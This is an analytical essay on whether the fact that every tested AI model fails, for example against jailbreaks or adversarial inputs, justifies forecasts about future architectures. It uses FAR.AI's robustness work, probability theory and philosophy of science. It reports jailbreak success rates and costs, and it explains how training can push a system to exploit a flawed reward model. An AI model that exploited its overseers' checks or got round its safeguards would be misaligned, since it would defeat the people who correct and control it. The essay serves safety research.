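# When failures of every existing AI model justify forecasts about future architectures

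## The inference from present failures to future systems

AI safety researchers often infer that future models will share the weaknesses of existing ones. They test many models for a weakness, such as giving a wildly wrong answer after someone tampers slightly with the input, find it in every one, and conclude that it belongs to this kind of system. Sometimes they are right. In other cases the weakness belonged only to the designs that engineers happened to try first, and a later design removed it. Laboratories and governments decide what to build, fund and permit partly on such forecasts, so it is useful to know when the inference is sound.

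### FAR.AI's forecast of 2023

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made such a forecast in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), which concerned adversarial robustness, a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately picks inputs to make it fail. FAR.AI wrote that, to its knowledge, no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Its examples included image classifiers, which mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice, as well as language models, robot controllers and programs that play the board game Go. Researchers had proposed many defences, but according to FAR.AI, attackers had either broken each one or not yet tried hard to break it. In a footnote, FAR.AI added that the best defences did stop most imperceptible changes, but still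 failed against visible changes that would not confuse a person.

FAR.AI worried more about how developers train AI than about outside attackers. Many proposals for alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend) rely on a helper system to train or check the main one. For example, a reward model learns from people's ratings to score the main system's outputs, and the main system learns to produce outputs that score higher. If the reward model makes exploitable mistakes, training pushes the main system towards exploiting them.

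FAR.AI used its own recent attack on a Go program to answer the objection that existing systems were not good enough yet. On that view, a system with human-level ability might understand the world as well as a person does and be no easier to fool. The Go program played better than any human but still lost to an opponent trained to find its blind spots. A Go program is narrow, and a more general system might do better, but language models were the most general systems of the time and remained exploitable even after training against attacks. FAR.AI also pointed to signs that making systems robust reduces their accuracy. One leading defence of 2022 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. If developers have to give up some capability to get robustness, the most capable system at any moment may be particularly vulnerable.

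FAR.AI did not think this settled the matter. It granted that more capable systems are often somewhat more robust, and it found it plausible that attacks work mainly because current systems are incompetent in ways that truly intelligent ones would not be. It therefore forecast with subjective probabilities for when researchers would solve the problem, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the whole economy.

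| When robustness arrives | Probability | FAR.AI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A new insight could come at any time, or defences could improve gradually along with capabilities |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Far more money would flow into defence, and AI systems could do part of the research |
| Never | 35% | Progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, and even humans fall for manipulation |

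"Solved" here meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could permanently trick a system into handing over 10% more in a trade.

FAR.AI knew of no system that had withstood attack, but it still estimated a 65% chance that somebody would eventually solve the problem. One reason was the history of cryptography, in which codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades until designers produced ciphers that have so far resisted them.

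### From the tested models to all future systems

An argument like FAR.AI's can contain several claims that are easy to mistake for one another:

1. Every model tested so far fails.
2. The next model will fail.
3. Every model of this architecture will fail.
4. Every future AI system will fail.

Each claim covers more systems than the one above it and needs support that the one above it does not.

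The observation that every tested model fails depends on how hard the testers try. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading language models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that get past a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack it ran. This does not make them exceptions to the general record, because FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks, based its headline figures on an attacker making little effort, and warned that a real expert could probably find far more ways past the safeguards.

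Predicting from past failures that the next model will fail requires assuming that developers will build it much as they built the last one and that attackers will try about as hard. This assumption is often safe. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, had spent two years attacking such models and had broken every one it tried. Anyone who had predicted a break each time would have been right every time. The assumption fails when a developer changes something that matters, and a list of past failures gives little indication of which changes would matter.

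A claim about a whole architecture is much broader than a claim about existing models. A neural network's architecture is the way its parts are arranged and connected, as distinct from the data and the method that developers use to train it. Most current language models share one architecture, the transformer, but differ in size, data and training. A claim about transformers covers every model that anyone could build on that design, including models trained in ways that nobody has tried.

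Robustness can vary a great deal within one architecture. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), Adam Gleave, co-founder and head of FAR.AI, described attacks on Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). In spam detection, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the smallest models and about 10% against the largest. On some other tasks, size made little difference. Extra training on examples of attacks helped more consistently, and doubling it doubled the computing power an attacker needed. The defender still needed orders of magnitude more computing power than the attacker. A failure rate measured on one transformer is therefore a poor guide to the rest, though these results do not show that any transformer is safe. Somebody who thinks that all transformers must fail needs a reason, based on the design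 itself, why no choice of size, data or training would help.

No sample exists for a claim about every future AI system, because the claim covers designs that nobody has invented. FAR.AI's 2023 essay noted that a tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible continuation of the game cannot lose, so the claim is already false if taken literally. FAR.AI's observation excludes such programs with the word "non-trivial", which is reasonable if people settle what counts as non-trivial before they look at which systems are vulnerable. Otherwise they could dismiss any system that resisted attack as too simple to count. Support for a claim this broad would have to apply to anything that solves the problem, whatever its design. A mathematical proof could do this if its assumptions held for all such systems.

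It helps to have words for what these claims disagree about. A model class is the set of systems that a forecast concerns, such as transformers, neural networks or all systems that learn from data. A weakness is intrinsic to a model class if every possible member must have it. It is contingent if all existing members share it but some possible member would lack it. In symbols, let *C* be the class, *E* its existing members, and *W(m)* the statement that system *m* has the weakness. Then:

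- intrinsic: *W(m)* holds for every *m* in *C*;
- contingent: *W(m)* holds for every *m* in *E*, but fails for at least one *m* that is in *C* and not in *E*.

The two definitions differ only over systems that do not exist yet, so finding the weakness in every system tested so far is compatible with either.

The answer also depends on which systems the class includes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes part of the recent progress in safeguards to monitoring that companies added around their models. A weakness could be intrinsic to a language model on its own but contingent for the product people use, which combines the model with its monitors.

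A system can be possible in principle but impractical to run. The exhaustive method that makes a tic-tac-toe program unbeatable is optimal for many other games too, but for most of them it would take far too much computation. Similarly, a weakness might be avoidable in principle even though every system without it is too expensive to build or run. For forecasting, it matters whether someone could build an exception at a price that someone would pay.

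### What it means for a model to fail

So far, "fails" has had three meanings. It can mean that the system goes wrong on at least one input, that it goes wrong on a sizeable share of some stated set of inputs, or that an attacker needs little time, money or skill to make it go wrong.

Software can have serious flaws that few people are able to find. FAR.AI observed in 2023 that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a remote attacker take full control, but that most attackers couldn't find one. A system that rarely fails in normal use may also be easy to exploit. For example, a Go program may win nearly all its normal games and still lose most games against an opponent who has learned the right trick.

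The same split has since appeared in language models. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also compared two systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and an already public attack to jailbreak the earlier system, but needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new attack to jailbreak the later one. A forecast that the later system would still have a universal jailbreak would have been correct, but a forecast that it would take an expert the same time to break would have been wrong by a factor of about 40.

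That comparison comes from one of the best-defended areas, so generalising from it would be a mistake. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The cost of developing an attack also differs between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. FAR.AI estimated that finding one for either of the two strongest models by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

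FAR.AI's original argument has a gap. Its observation that every system falls to a well-resourced attacker is mostly evidence that failures exist, but its probabilities are about whether anyone could practically exploit AI systems to catastrophic effect. A system could have flaws that a determined expert will always find and still count as "solved" in FAR.AI's sense, if exploiting them is slow and the damage is limited. The essay did say that machine-learning systems were often alarmingly easy to exploit, which is relevant to how much effort an attack takes, but it was describing 2023, and some systems now take far more effort to exploit.

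In 2024 Gleave still thought the balance heavily favoured attackers. In a later interview about the leaderboard, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave recalled a decade of work on robustness and deep scepticism that anyone would solve it, but said that defenders now seemed to have the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many exchanges. An attack on an image classifier needs only one wrong output, whereas getting this kind of help requires the model to understand a harmful aim and go along with it for thousands of words, without the model or any separate monitor noticing. Gleave still estimated that experts could find a universal jailbreak in the best models in weeks, and did not think that current defences would stop a nation state. Gleave's change of mind was about how much effort an attack takes, and it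 concerned a narrower problem than the 2023 forecast, which covered helper systems such as reward models, so it does not show that the forecast was wrong.

Governments can face the same ambiguity. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after the jailbreak was dealt with. The existence of a jailbreak would be hard to use as a general trigger for restrictions, because testers who look long enough have so far found one in nearly every model, and fixing one doesn't show how hard the next one would be to find.

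### Whether to wait, fund a fix or build around the weakness

The practical choice turns on which kind of weakness one is facing and on what would remove it.

Waiting makes sense if general progress will remove the weakness. Gleave pointed out that more computing power and data eventually solved some problems that had resisted more than a decade of research. The evidence on robustness is less encouraging. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust unless developers trained them explicitly for safety. Davies likewise found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the large gains to targeted investment by companies.

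Funding a fix makes sense if the weakness is contingent and someone has an idea of how to remove it. FAR.AI made this case for the weaker models on its leaderboard, arguing that every flaw it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. It wrote, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." The argument is strong for those flaws, because two other models had withstood the same attacks, but it provides little evidence about attacks that FAR.AI did not run. *Scaling Trends* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Howe and colleagues, found attackers ahead at every model size but projected that defenders would eventually overtake them if the trends in model size and adversarial training continued.

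If the weakness is intrinsic, or a fix will come too late, developers can still design the surrounding system so that failures do less harm. FAR.AI's 2023 essay favoured this approach, which it called fault-tolerant alignment, and compared it to limiting a computer program's permissions instead of repairing every bug in it. For example, developers could prevent the main system from querying the helpers that check it, or use several different kinds of checks so that at least one is likely to detect a problem. They could also return the main system to an earlier version whenever they correct the reward model. The reward model would then only have to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way, which is easier than resisting every exploit the first time. However, a helper that supplies the training signal cannot be fully isolated from the system it trains.

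A weakness can be contingent and still call for this third approach. FAR.AI gave a 45% chance to researchers finding a solution only after transformative AI has arrived. Developers would then have to train the systems leading up to transformative AI with helpers that are still exploitable, much as if no solution existed. Including the 35% chance it gave to researchers never finding a solution, FAR.AI put the chance of developers having to work under those conditions at 80%.

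## What a run of failures can show

Suppose testers check thirty AI models for some weakness and find it in every one. We can use elementary probability to work out how strongly this record supports a forecast about the next model, and how strongly it supports the claim that the weakness is intrinsic to all possible models. The forecast needs few assumptions. Support for the broader claim depends heavily on how plausible the claim was before the testing and on how much the thirty models have in common, neither of which can be determined from the number of failures alone.

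### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the usual starting point, the rule of succession, in 1774. Let *p* be the unknown share of models of this kind that have the weakness. Laplace's method treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. It also treats the models as independent draws for any given *p*, so that *n* failures in a row have probability *p*^*n*. Averaging over all values of *p* gives the overall chance of *n* straight failures:

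∫₀¹ *p*^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same step, the chance of *n* + 1 straight failures is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by the chance of *n* straight failures gives the chance that the next model fails when the first *n* all did:

P(next fails) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

For the next *m* models all to fail, the same division gives:

P(next *m* all fail) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After thirty failures, the chance that the next model fails is 31/32, or about 97%. The chance that the next thirty all fail is 31/61, or about 51%, and the chance that the next three hundred all fail is about 9%. The chance drops steeply because we can't tell from thirty failures whether every model has the weakness or nearly every model does. If 98% of models had it, thirty failures in a row would still happen more than half the time, but three hundred in a row would be very unlikely.

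Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Counting 1,826,213 days of recorded history, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989) writes in *The Rule of Succession* that this may have brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote. But Laplace knew that the rule was meant for someone with no other relevant knowledge, and people know a good deal about why the sun rises. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan made the same point about general laws. In a passage reprinted by Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, he calculated that after 100 matching cases the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all matching. He called such figures "merely minima", which other knowledge can raise. For AI models, that knowledge could be an argument about how the systems work.

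The rule also assumes that the tested models are a fair sample. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad redid Laplace's calculation for balls drawn at random, without replacement, from an urn containing *N* balls. He got the same chance as Laplace for the next ball. If the first *n* balls match, the chance that all *N* match is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). So if developers will eventually build 1,000 models of some kind and the first thirty fail, there is a 3% chance that all 1,000 will fail. But as Zabell points out, a person who studies ravens only sees the ones nearby. Developers likewise copy what worked last time instead of picking designs at random, so existing models come from a small neighbourhood of the possible ones.

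The order of the results also doesn't matter under Laplace's rule. Thirty models that each took minutes to break count the same as thirty models that each took ten times as long to break as the one before. A forecaster who saw the second record would reasonably expect an exception sooner, since developers study earlier failures and change their designs in response.

### Why a universal claim needs some probability in advance

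As *m* grows without limit, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) shrinks to zero. Laplace's rule therefore gives zero probability to the claim that all of an unlimited number of possible models have the weakness, however many failures testers have seen. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to illustrate this problem. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but on that evidence alone Laplace's rule gives it a probability of zero.

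This result follows from Laplace's starting assumption, so it is not evidence against universal claims. Spreading probability evenly over all values of *p* gives the single value *p* = 1 a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a way for a general law to become probable without anyone having to examine nearly every case. In 1919, in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*, they objected to building the whole theory on equally likely alternatives, because in many scientific problems nobody can divide the possibilities that way. Two years later, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts, they proposed giving a general law some prior probability of its own, meaning probability before the evidence comes in. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory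 of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys later used the same method in a textbook, reserving part of the prior for populations whose members are all alike.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked through a version that gave the law a prior probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over all values of *p*, as Laplace had done with the whole. After *n* matching cases, the probability of the law is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same fraction Laplace had obtained for the next case alone. Thirty failures would make the universal claim 97% likely, and the chance that the next thirty models all fail would be 98%, compared with 51% under Laplace's prior.

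Both sets of figures come from the same thirty failures. They differ only because Haldane treated the universal claim as a serious possibility from the start. So someone who thinks a weakness is intrinsic needs a reason, independent of the failures, to have taken that idea seriously before counting them.

Even *p* = 1 would not mean that the weakness is intrinsic. Developers might only ever build designs that have it, while some design that nobody builds would have worked.

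### Comparing an intrinsic weakness with a contingent one

The approach of Wrinch and Jeffreys leads to a simple calculation with two hypotheses. Suppose that before any testing there is a 20% chance the weakness is intrinsic and an 80% chance it is contingent. If it is intrinsic, every model fails. If it is contingent, suppose each independently designed model still fails with probability 0.8, because the weakness is hard to avoid.

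The calculation is easiest with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each failure was certain if the weakness is intrinsic and had probability 0.8 if it is contingent, so each failure multiplies the odds by 1/0.8 = 1.25. For a general failure probability *q* under the contingent hypothesis:

odds after *n* failures = 0.25 × (1/*q*)^*n*

With *q* = 0.8, thirty failures multiply the odds by about 808, raising the probability from 20% to about 99.5%. Two failures multiply the odds by only 1.56, raising the probability from 20% to about 28%.

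The answer is sensitive to *q*, as the following table shows for the same 20% prior.

| Chance that each design fails if the weakness is contingent | After 2 failures | After 10 failures | After 30 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 70% | 99.5% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 29% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 22% | 25% |

If nearly all designs would fail even if the weakness were contingent, thirty failures do little to show that it is intrinsic. They still support a confident forecast that the next model will fail. In the bottom row, the chance of that is above 99%, although the weakness is probably contingent. Forecasts about a longer search depend more on whether the weakness is intrinsic. If 1% of designs escape it, a search through 300 independent designs would have about a 95% chance of finding one, but no search would succeed if the weakness is intrinsic.

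The calculation also assumes that *q* is known, which it usually isn't. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula that allows for uncertainty about *q*. Suppose that *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, with higher values more likely and an average of 0.8. Thirty failures then multiply the odds by 8.5 instead of 808, and the probability that the weakness is intrinsic rises from 20% to 68% instead of to 99.5%. It rises less because very high values of *q*, which fixing *q* at 0.8 excluded, explain thirty failures almost as well as an intrinsic weakness does. The 99.5% figure therefore depends on being sure that about one design in five would escape a contingent weakness of this sort.

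A single model that truly lacks the weakness would refute the intrinsic hypothesis, no matter how many earlier models failed. But testers can rarely be sure they have found one. The two language models that withstood every attack on FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, may still have the weakness.

### How many of the failures are independent

The calculation treated the models as independent designs. If the thirty models are small variations on one design, they are closer to one case than to thirty. Statisticians allow for this by estimating the effective number of independent cases, which is the number of unrelated cases that would carry as much information as the related ones.

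The usual formula comes from the variance of an average. If *n* measurements each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *r*, their average has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *k* unrelated measurements has variance *σ*²/*k*. The two are equal when

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*k* equals *n* when there is no correlation, but with any positive correlation it never exceeds 1/*r*, however many cases there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models provide less evidence than two independent ones. The next table uses the effective number in the calculation above, again with a 20% prior and *q* = 0.8.

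| Average correlation among 30 models | Effective number of independent cases | Probability that the weakness is intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 25% |

The formula assumes that all the measurements have the same variance and that a single average correlation describes how they are related. It was also designed for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide for weighing two hypotheses. In the example with an unknown *q*, all thirty models share the same unknown failure rate, so their results have a correlation of 1/6. The formula reduces them to about five independent cases, while the exact calculation gives them the weight of nearly ten. Both figures are far below thirty, but a probability calculated from the formula's answer may not be accurate to within a few percentage points.

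How much a run of failures shows depends on how strongly the models' failures would be correlated if the weakness were contingent. Researchers can't estimate this from an unbroken run of failures, because a correlation is undefined when every result is the same. They can only measure something related, such as whether models make the same mistakes on test questions.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) estimated how many independent models would carry as much information as 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, but five of the models came from a single family. Across about 20,000 questions, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The paper's estimate was 2.86 independent models, with a range of 2.5 to 3.6 across three sets of questions. It used the participation ratio, which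 in effect replaces *r* in the simpler formula with the average of *r*². The simpler formula would give about 1.7. Part of the correlation probably arises because some questions are hard for any model to answer, just as some attacks are hard for any model to resist.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Stanford's. Models with the same base architecture, a narrower category than "transformer", agreed about 8 points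 more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one that recorded architecture.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models had different developers and base architectures. If the same holds for a weakness such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, each new leading model's failure adds less evidence than a simple count of failures would suggest. Models can also be related in ways that outsiders don't know about. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

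Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known, such as whether some event would happen by a given date. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones. The comparison probably overstates the difference between models and people, because the human figures come from other questions. The measure itself also produces some correlation, because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast on a question. When something surprising happens, two cautious forecasters will both have large errors.

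Choosing models from different companies is therefore a poor way to get independent cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried a more direct measure. They collected 38 language models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers that share structure compress better together than apart. Pairs whose answers shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested, even after adjusting for the meaning of the answers and the models' accuracy. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.22, but a tester could use a measure like this to pick models whose failures would be more informative.

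All of these studies measured wrong answers to questions, and models could be more or less alike in their security weaknesses than in their factual errors. A weakness can also persist while the inputs that trigger it change. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that retraining a model on the same data affects which inputs break it more than it affects whether it breaks.

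The effective number of independent cases also depends on the claim. Thirty transformers with different data and training methods might count as several cases for a claim about transformers, but as little more than one for a claim about all neural networks, because they share an architecture. For the broader claim, testing one very different architecture could raise the effective number more than testing another hundred transformers would.

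### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a record of failure justifies a forecast of failure. In 1981 Larry Laudan pointed out that many once-successful scientific theories, such as the phlogiston theory of combustion, turned out to be false. Philosophers have used such cases to argue that the success of current theories is no good reason to think them true, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

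Similarly, many defences for AI systems, including a long series for image classifiers, did well in their first tests before attackers broke them. A pessimist would conclude that the next defence to pass its first tests will break too.

Some philosophers, including Peter Lewis, P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, have replied that such arguments neglect the base rate, the share of all proposed theories that are true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that researchers propose 1,000 defences, of which 10 work. All 10 pass the first tests, and so do 5% of the others, by mistake. Attackers later break about 50 of the roughly 60 defences that passed. The tests were still useful, because passing raised a defence's chance of working from 1% to 17%.

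Now suppose a new architecture makes the problem easier, so that half of the proposed defences work. Then 500 sound defences and 25 unsound ones would pass the same tests, so a defence that passed would have a 95% chance of being sound. The earlier record, in which attackers broke five out of six, would be a bad guide to the new architecture even though the tests were the same.

This reply weakens the pessimist's argument without showing that optimism is right. Nobody knows in advance whether a new architecture has raised the base rate of defences that hold. A record in which every defence broke is also evidence that this rate was very low, and the pessimist should expect it to stay low unless something relevant changes. The pessimist has a good case that the next defence of a familiar kind will fail, and a weaker case that a defence that depends on a new design will.

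Critics of Laudan have also objected that the discarded theories were often not the most successful of their time, and that later theories kept parts of them. Both objections apply in part to AI defences. A defence that its designers barely tested is a poor precedent for one that experts have attacked for months. Successive systems can also become harder to break even if all of them are eventually broken, and a list of breaks would not show this.

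### Unconceived alternatives

The pessimistic induction would lead people to expect more failures, but a related argument by the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to doubt that a weakness is intrinsic. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals. In 2006 Stanford argued from historical cases that scientists had repeatedly overlooked plausible rivals that others thought of later. If such rivals probably still exist, eliminating the known ones does not show that the remaining theory is true.

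*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts this in terms of probability by adding a catch-all hypothesis that all the available theories are false. Eliminating a theory shifts its probability to the ones that remain, including the catch-all. If the best theory and the catch-all start out equally likely, the best theory can't rise above about 50% even after scientists eliminate every other known theory, because the catch-all makes no specific predictions that anyone could test.

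An argument that a weakness is intrinsic can have the same structure. Researchers try larger models, more data, different training and a few changes of architecture, and when all of these fail, they conclude that nothing would work. The catch-all hypothesis is that some design nobody has thought of lacks the weakness. If that was as plausible at the start as an intrinsic weakness, the two are still equally likely after every known design has been ruled out.

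Dividing the possibilities into "transformers" and "everything else" covers every case but doesn't help, because "everything else" is too vague to test. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes this point with the hypothesis that the Earth's rotation fully explains the Sun's apparent motion. The denial of this hypothesis covers so many possibilities that it predicts nothing in particular. Similarly, experiments on a few non-transformer architectures test only those architectures, not everything else in the category.

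The same paper contains objections to Stanford. The historical cases show that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, but not that alternatives probably exist in a new case. For AI, past surprises in architecture show that researchers may have missed a good design, but give little reason to think that design would lack the weakness in question. And if people can't tell when they have considered every option, they can't easily tell which arguments by elimination have left one out.

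Evidence could also accumulate that few alternatives remain. The paper suggests looking for long stability despite vigorous efforts to find rivals, and for funding that reaches unpopular approaches. The second sign is weak in deep learning if most researchers work on variations of one architecture. An impossibility theorem covering the whole class of architectures would be stronger evidence, because it would not depend on a search for alternatives.

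### The no-alternatives argument

Stanford warns against reading too much into a failed search. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue that a failed search can still be evidence. They had in mind theories that physicists can't yet test directly, such as string theory. Some physicists trust such theories partly because nobody has found a good alternative despite years of trying.

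Their proof uses the unknown number of alternatives and a measure of how difficult it is to find one, given the skill and resources of the people searching. It has five conditions:

1. For anyone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failed search is no further evidence about whether the theory is correct.
2. The number of alternatives and the difficulty of the problem are independent.
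3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be correct.
5. For at least two numbers that might be the true number of alternatives, the smaller one makes both a failed search and a correct theory more likely.

Under these conditions, failing to find an alternative always raises the probability that the theory is correct. Roughly, a failed search makes it more likely that few alternatives exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be correct. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

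A simpler form of the argument applies to AI weaknesses. Let the "alternatives" be possible designs in the model class that lack the weakness. The weakness is intrinsic exactly when the number of such designs is zero, so the first and fourth conditions hold automatically. A failed search for an exception is therefore some evidence that the weakness is intrinsic, provided that the search had a chance of finding one if it existed.

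The strength of this evidence is a separate question. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search can also support the idea that the problem is too difficult for current science, and may support it more strongly. As an invented example, suppose again that an intrinsic weakness has a 20% prior, and split the remaining 80% equally between a contingent weakness that is easy to remove and one that is hard to remove. Suppose also that years of research would fail with probability 0.1 if the weakness is easy to remove and 0.9 if it is hard.

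| Hypothesis | Before the search | After the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 20% | 33% |
| Contingent and hard to remove | 40% | 60% |
| Contingent and easy to remove | 40% | 7% |

The failed search makes an intrinsic weakness more likely, but it mainly shows that there was no easy fix. For the next year or two, the forecast is nearly the same whether the weakness is intrinsic or contingent but hard to remove. The forecasts differ when researchers gain better tools or much more money, because these can help them remove a contingent weakness but not an intrinsic one.

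Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, attacks the fourth condition, arguing that the number of rivals to a theory has no obvious bearing on whether the theory is correct, and that to suppose it does is to assume what the proof was meant to establish. Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, in which eliminating one makes a background assumption less likely, which then lowers the probability of other hypotheses that imply it. The counterexample is unconvincing because it counts the same elimination twice. Ordinary updating already lowers the background assumption from 50% to 44%, and it still raises each surviving hypothesis from 10% to 11%. The objection about the number of rivals is a serious problem for the argument in physics, but it does not affect the version about AI weaknesses, because the conclusion there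 is about the number of alternatives.

The second condition is unnecessary. Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general result that allows the number of alternatives and the complexity of the problem to depend on each other. This is useful for AI, where a scarcity of workable designs might well go along with a poor understanding of the problem.

The most important objection here comes from Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*. The proof shows that a failed search adds some support, but the amount could be negligible, and Menon argues that significant support requires implausible assumptions about how many alternatives there might be. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary assumptions are plausible in a successful research field. By that standard,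 a failure to fix a weakness is the strongest evidence that no fix exists when it happens in a field that usually fixes comparable weaknesses. If researchers in a field have seldom produced a lasting fix for anything similar, another failure is likely whether or not a fix exists.

The variety of models tested matters as well as the number. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that scientists most need to develop competing theories when experimental tests are scarce, because otherwise a research programme can degenerate. For a weakness that every transformer shares, this is a reason to fund work on architectures that differ from transformers in the features the architectural argument depends on. If such a design avoided the weakness, that would show the weakness is not intrinsic to neural networks in general. If it failed too, its failure would be more informative than another failure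 by a close relative of the models already tested.

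## Knapsack ciphers, broken one after another

Codebreakers drew conclusions from long runs of failures well before anyone built a neural network, and we can now check some of their forecasts against decades of results.

### Poe's claim and the one-time pad

The broadest forecast came from Edgar Allan Poe in *A Few Words on Secret Writing*, an 1841 magazine essay: "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve." Poe had some evidence from messages that readers sent at his invitation, with arbitrary marks in place of letters. He solved between 36 and 100 of them, according to The Public Domain Review's *Edgar Allan Poe's "The Gold-Bug" (1843)*. But such ciphers are flawed because, if a mark always stands for the same letter, the most common marks probably stand for the most common letters, and a patient reader can work out the rest. A month later, in an addendum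 to *Secret Writing*, Poe said that he did not propose to solve all ciphers himself.

Claude Shannon refuted the general claim in 1949 by proving that one cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. Sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, and use it only once. The sender compares each message bit with the matching key bit, writing 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so the message 1011 and the key 0110 give 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 can't rule out any four-bit message, because exactly one key would have turned each message into 1101, and all keys were equally likely. For a message *m* of *n* bits and an intercepted text *c*, P(*c* | *m*) = 1/2^*n* whatever *m* is, so by Bayes' rule P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). The eavesdropper learns only the message's length, however much ingenuity or computing power they have.

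Shannon also proved that this kind of security requires a key at least as long as the message. Every possible message has to remain possible after the interception, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. The sender and receiver also have to share the key in secret beforehand. The proof refuted Poe's universal claim but didn't settle whether a cipher with a short, reusable key could be secure, and codebreakers kept breaking ciphers of that kind.

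### Hiding an easy knapsack in a hard one

Knapsack ciphers are a much narrower family and a form of public-key encryption. The receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret a second key for decrypting it, so two people can communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

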